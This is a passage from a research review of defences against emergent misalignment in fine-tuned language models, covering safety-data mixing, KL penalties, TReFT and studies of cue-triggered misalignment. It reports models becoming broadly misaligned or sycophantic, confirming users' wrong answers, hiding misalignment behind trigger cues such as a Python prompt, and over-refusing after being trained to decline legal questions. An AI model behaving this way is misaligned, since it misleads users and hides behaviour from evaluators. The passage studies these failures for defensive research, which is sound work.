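In the first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers as A. They wanted a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, as a stand-in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. They had a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 and counted any answer below 80 as misaligned, because the original model's answers never scored lower.

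Mixing safety examples into the training data without up-weighting them didn't protect the model's general alignment, which was slightly worse than with no safety data. Up-weighting those examples improved general alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of general alignment and medical task learning. Longer training with the KL penalty improved the tradeoff further, but no method removed it. Results varied little between repeated runs, although the score for the medical task came from only eight questions.

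The safety examples were part of the problem. They came from a preference dataset, and some of the preferred answers were good only compared with the rejected ones. Imitating them could teach mediocre behaviour, whereas DPO used the comparison and the KL penalty didn't treat the answers as targets. Mixing in a more diverse safety dataset worked better.

### Arithmetic that taught agreement

The second experiment used a dataset with no bad answers. Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked for confirmation. Every proposed answer was correct, so the model always agreed.

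Training improved the model's arithmetic, including on remainders, which the dataset never mentioned. It also made the model more likely to confirm a user's wrong answers, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This happened with greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical questions, with a larger effect for other mathematics than for capitals or medicine. The problem could not have shown up in the loss because no user in the data was wrong.

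For A, the researchers used examples in which the assistant corrected a user's mistake about a capital city. Gradient projection gave the best balance of mathematical skill and honest disagreement, and the KL penalty and representation matching also looked promising. But the 95% confidence intervals were wide, even with six runs per method, so the ranking is uncertain. Gradient projection also has no obvious strength setting, so developers can't easily adjust the balance.

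The subject of the safety examples also mattered. Only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. A developer would therefore have to guess in advance where the unwanted behavior will appear.

Both datasets had flaws that a careful reader could have spotted. The results may not carry over to data with subtler ones.

### Learning the exceptions

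To study why mixing fails, Azarbal and colleagues built a toy version of the problem. They taught a small Gemma model to name a colour when given a point on a square and a word. The words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The correct colour followed one rule for the six categories of real words and another for random strings. The model learned both rules perfectly.

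They then fine-tuned it on a new rule for positive emotions only, using nine words with 20 points each. The model learned the new rule, but its accuracy on every other category dropped to zero. Random guessing among three colours would have scored about a third, so the model was probably applying the new rule to everything.

Next they added 20 points coloured by the old rule for a single word from another category, such as one food, as a kind of safety example. The model coloured that word correctly but still got other foods and most of the remaining categories wrong. The mixed data fit both "keep the old rule except for positive emotions" and "use the new rule except for this one food". The second solution was apparently easier to reach given the direction in which the task data pushed the model. If a model already fits the added examples perfectly, giving them more weight does not make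 it choose the first solution.

More variety helped, with five words from one category raising accuracy across that category and often in others. Random strings were the easiest to protect, and one string recovered much of the lost accuracy on unseen strings. Negative emotions were the hardest, and protecting them rarely helped any other category. One possible explanation is that a model can easily separate "happy" from gibberish but not from "sad". The results also suggest that the safety examples closest to the task are the most useful but also the most likely to interfere with it.

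The toy task is far simpler than giving advice, and Azarbal and colleagues don't claim that it captures the whole problem. For instance, it doesn't explain why up-weighting the safety examples helped in the medical experiment. The model in that experiment presumably hadn't fitted those examples perfectly, so their weight still mattered.

### Is a KL penalty different from mixing?

A reader of *Selective Generalization* was surprised by the gap between the two methods. The reader suggested that if the safety answers came from the original model, a KL penalty should amount to giving those answers more weight. One of the researchers replied that the answers came from an outside dataset, so mixing them in taught the model that dataset's style, while the penalty kept the model close to its own earlier behaviour.

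The reader's intuition is nearly right. Write π₀ for the original model, π for the trained one, and KL(p, q) for the average of log(p/q) over answers drawn from p. If the safety answers are samples from π₀, their mean loss is

average of −log π(y) = KL(π₀, π) + constant

Mixing in the model's own answers is therefore a KL penalty on average, but it differs from the study's penalty in two ways. Mixing penalizes KL(π₀, π), while the study penalized KL(π, π₀), which increases more when the model starts to do something new. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 10%, KL(π, π₀) is 0.37, while KL(π₀, π) is only 0.10. Mixing also uses only a few sampled answers, so training can keep lowering the loss by making those particular answers more likely, whereas the study's penalty is lowest when the fine-tuned model matches the original.

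Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested mixing the model's own answers into the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four narrow datasets of bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, and added 5% safe examples (about 270). The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training domain | Incoherent, general questions |
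|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Mixing, ready-made answers | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Mixing, the model's own answers | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| Mixing, selected answers | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| KL penalty on the task data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |

The selected answers were those on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model, with refusals removed. They were the most effective, which fits the idea that the choice of safety data matters more than the amount. The model's own answers prevented misalignment only slightly better than ready-made ones, and on a model with 32 billion parameters the two were about equal, at 5.1% and 5.2%. Using the model's own answers more clearly reduced the number of incoherent answers. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

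Here plain mixing removed most of the misalignment, although it had failed in the medical experiment with a similar number of safety examples. The two studies defined misalignment differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, while Azarbal and colleagues counted anything below 80. Slightly careless advice would therefore count as misaligned only under Azarbal and colleagues' definition. The safety data and the base models also differed.

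The KL row shows why the choice of data for the penalty matters. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the task data, so it penalised the change that training was meant to produce, and the model learned only about half as much of the narrow behaviour. In another test, the model had to do algebra with the operators' meanings swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached only 0% or 1%. A penalty on chosen safety data lets the model change on the task, as long as the model can tell the two kinds of input apart.

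None of these experiments compares a KL penalty with training on the model's own answers, using the same safety prompts for both. But the theory and available results suggest that much of the gap in *Selective Generalization* came from the quality of the answers in A.

### Protecting the chat template

Before a chatbot reads a user's message, software wraps it in a fixed template, which usually includes a default system prompt. The template's tokens are the same in every conversation, so a model that links bad advice to the template will give bad advice about everything. Zhao, Wu and colleagues argue in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* that misalignment often spreads this way.

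The researchers tested the idea by editing what fine-tuned models had stored about the template. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called its key and value, and uses them when processing later tokens. In models trained on bad financial advice, the researchers replaced the keys and values of the tokens before the user's message with those from the original model. This raised the alignment score on general questions from 40.8 to 90.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.7 to 86.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the keys and values of the question itself helped less. Even small changes to the template's text, such as different capitalization, could restore good answers.

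Their remedy, Token-Regularized Fine-Tuning (TReFT), is a targeted loss on these tokens:

L = CE(T) + λ × average over layers and template tokens of (|k − k₀|²/|k₀|² + |v − v₀|²/|v₀|²)

Here k and v are a token's key and value, and k₀ and v₀ are their original versions. The template comes before the question, so k₀ and v₀ are the same for every example and only need to be computed once. The method requires no safety data.

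The next table compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B after training on bad legal advice. A high general score means the model stayed aligned elsewhere, and a low legal score means it learned the task.

| Method | General score | Legal score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Mixing in safe examples | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| KL penalty on the task data | 66.5 | 19.5 |
| KL penalty on the safe examples | 68.8 | 20.3 |
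| TReFT on the tokens before the question | 85.6 | 27.7 |
| TReFT on all prompt tokens | 91.5 | 76.9 |

The KL penalty on safe examples did only slightly better than mixing those examples into the training data, and the model learned the task somewhat less well. This is further evidence that the large gap in the medical experiment isn't a general rule. TReFT protected the model much better than either method, but it also made the model learn less of the bad legal advice. When TReFT was applied to every prompt token, the model barely learned the task.

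On a score that combines task learning with general alignment, TReFT came first in 15 of 16 combinations of four models and four subjects. Mixing won the other by a small margin. TReFT also worked on ordinary habits. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to decline legal questions, it also declined 68% of unrelated questions. With TReFT, it declined 20% of unrelated questions and still declined every legal question.

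Which tokens to protect depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the tokens before the question had no effect, but restoring those after it did. Applying TReFT to those later tokens raised the model's general score from 46.7 to 72.9 after training on bad legal advice, a smaller improvement than on Llama. Misalignment could still appear when the researchers removed the template's whole opening from training, so a model that can't rely on one shared feature may use another.

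### Does the safety term remove the behaviour or hide it?

A safety term can only constrain a model on inputs like those in A. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the usual test questions with and without a system prompt requesting the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

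| Model | Insecure code in training data | Plain questions | With the Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The models trained on mixed data had learned to use the prompt's format as a cue, although by the plain test mixing had almost solved the problem, even when only a tenth of the data was safe. GPT-4.1 had written the safe answers itself, so mixing in a model's own answers doesn't prevent this. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty on the same conversations, but it might leave the same gap because it wouldn't measure behaviour on prompts that look like code.

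The cue can also be a topic. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Training on safe data after the bad data worked better than training on both together. With 10,000 safe conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate on plain questions.

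Answer length is another possible cue. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice didn't bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one base model, but the result suggests that a safety dataset of long, careful answers may look more protective than one of short answers for reasons unrelated to safety.

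The misalignment rate that nearly all these studies report is an average, usually over a few questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, replaced it with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They used 3,202 test items and excluded any that overlapped with a model's training subject. Across eight models and 13 datasets, some models had nearly the same overall rate but very different mixtures of behaviours. A safety term that halved the overall rate could therefore leave one of the eight behaviours unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences between models may be noise.
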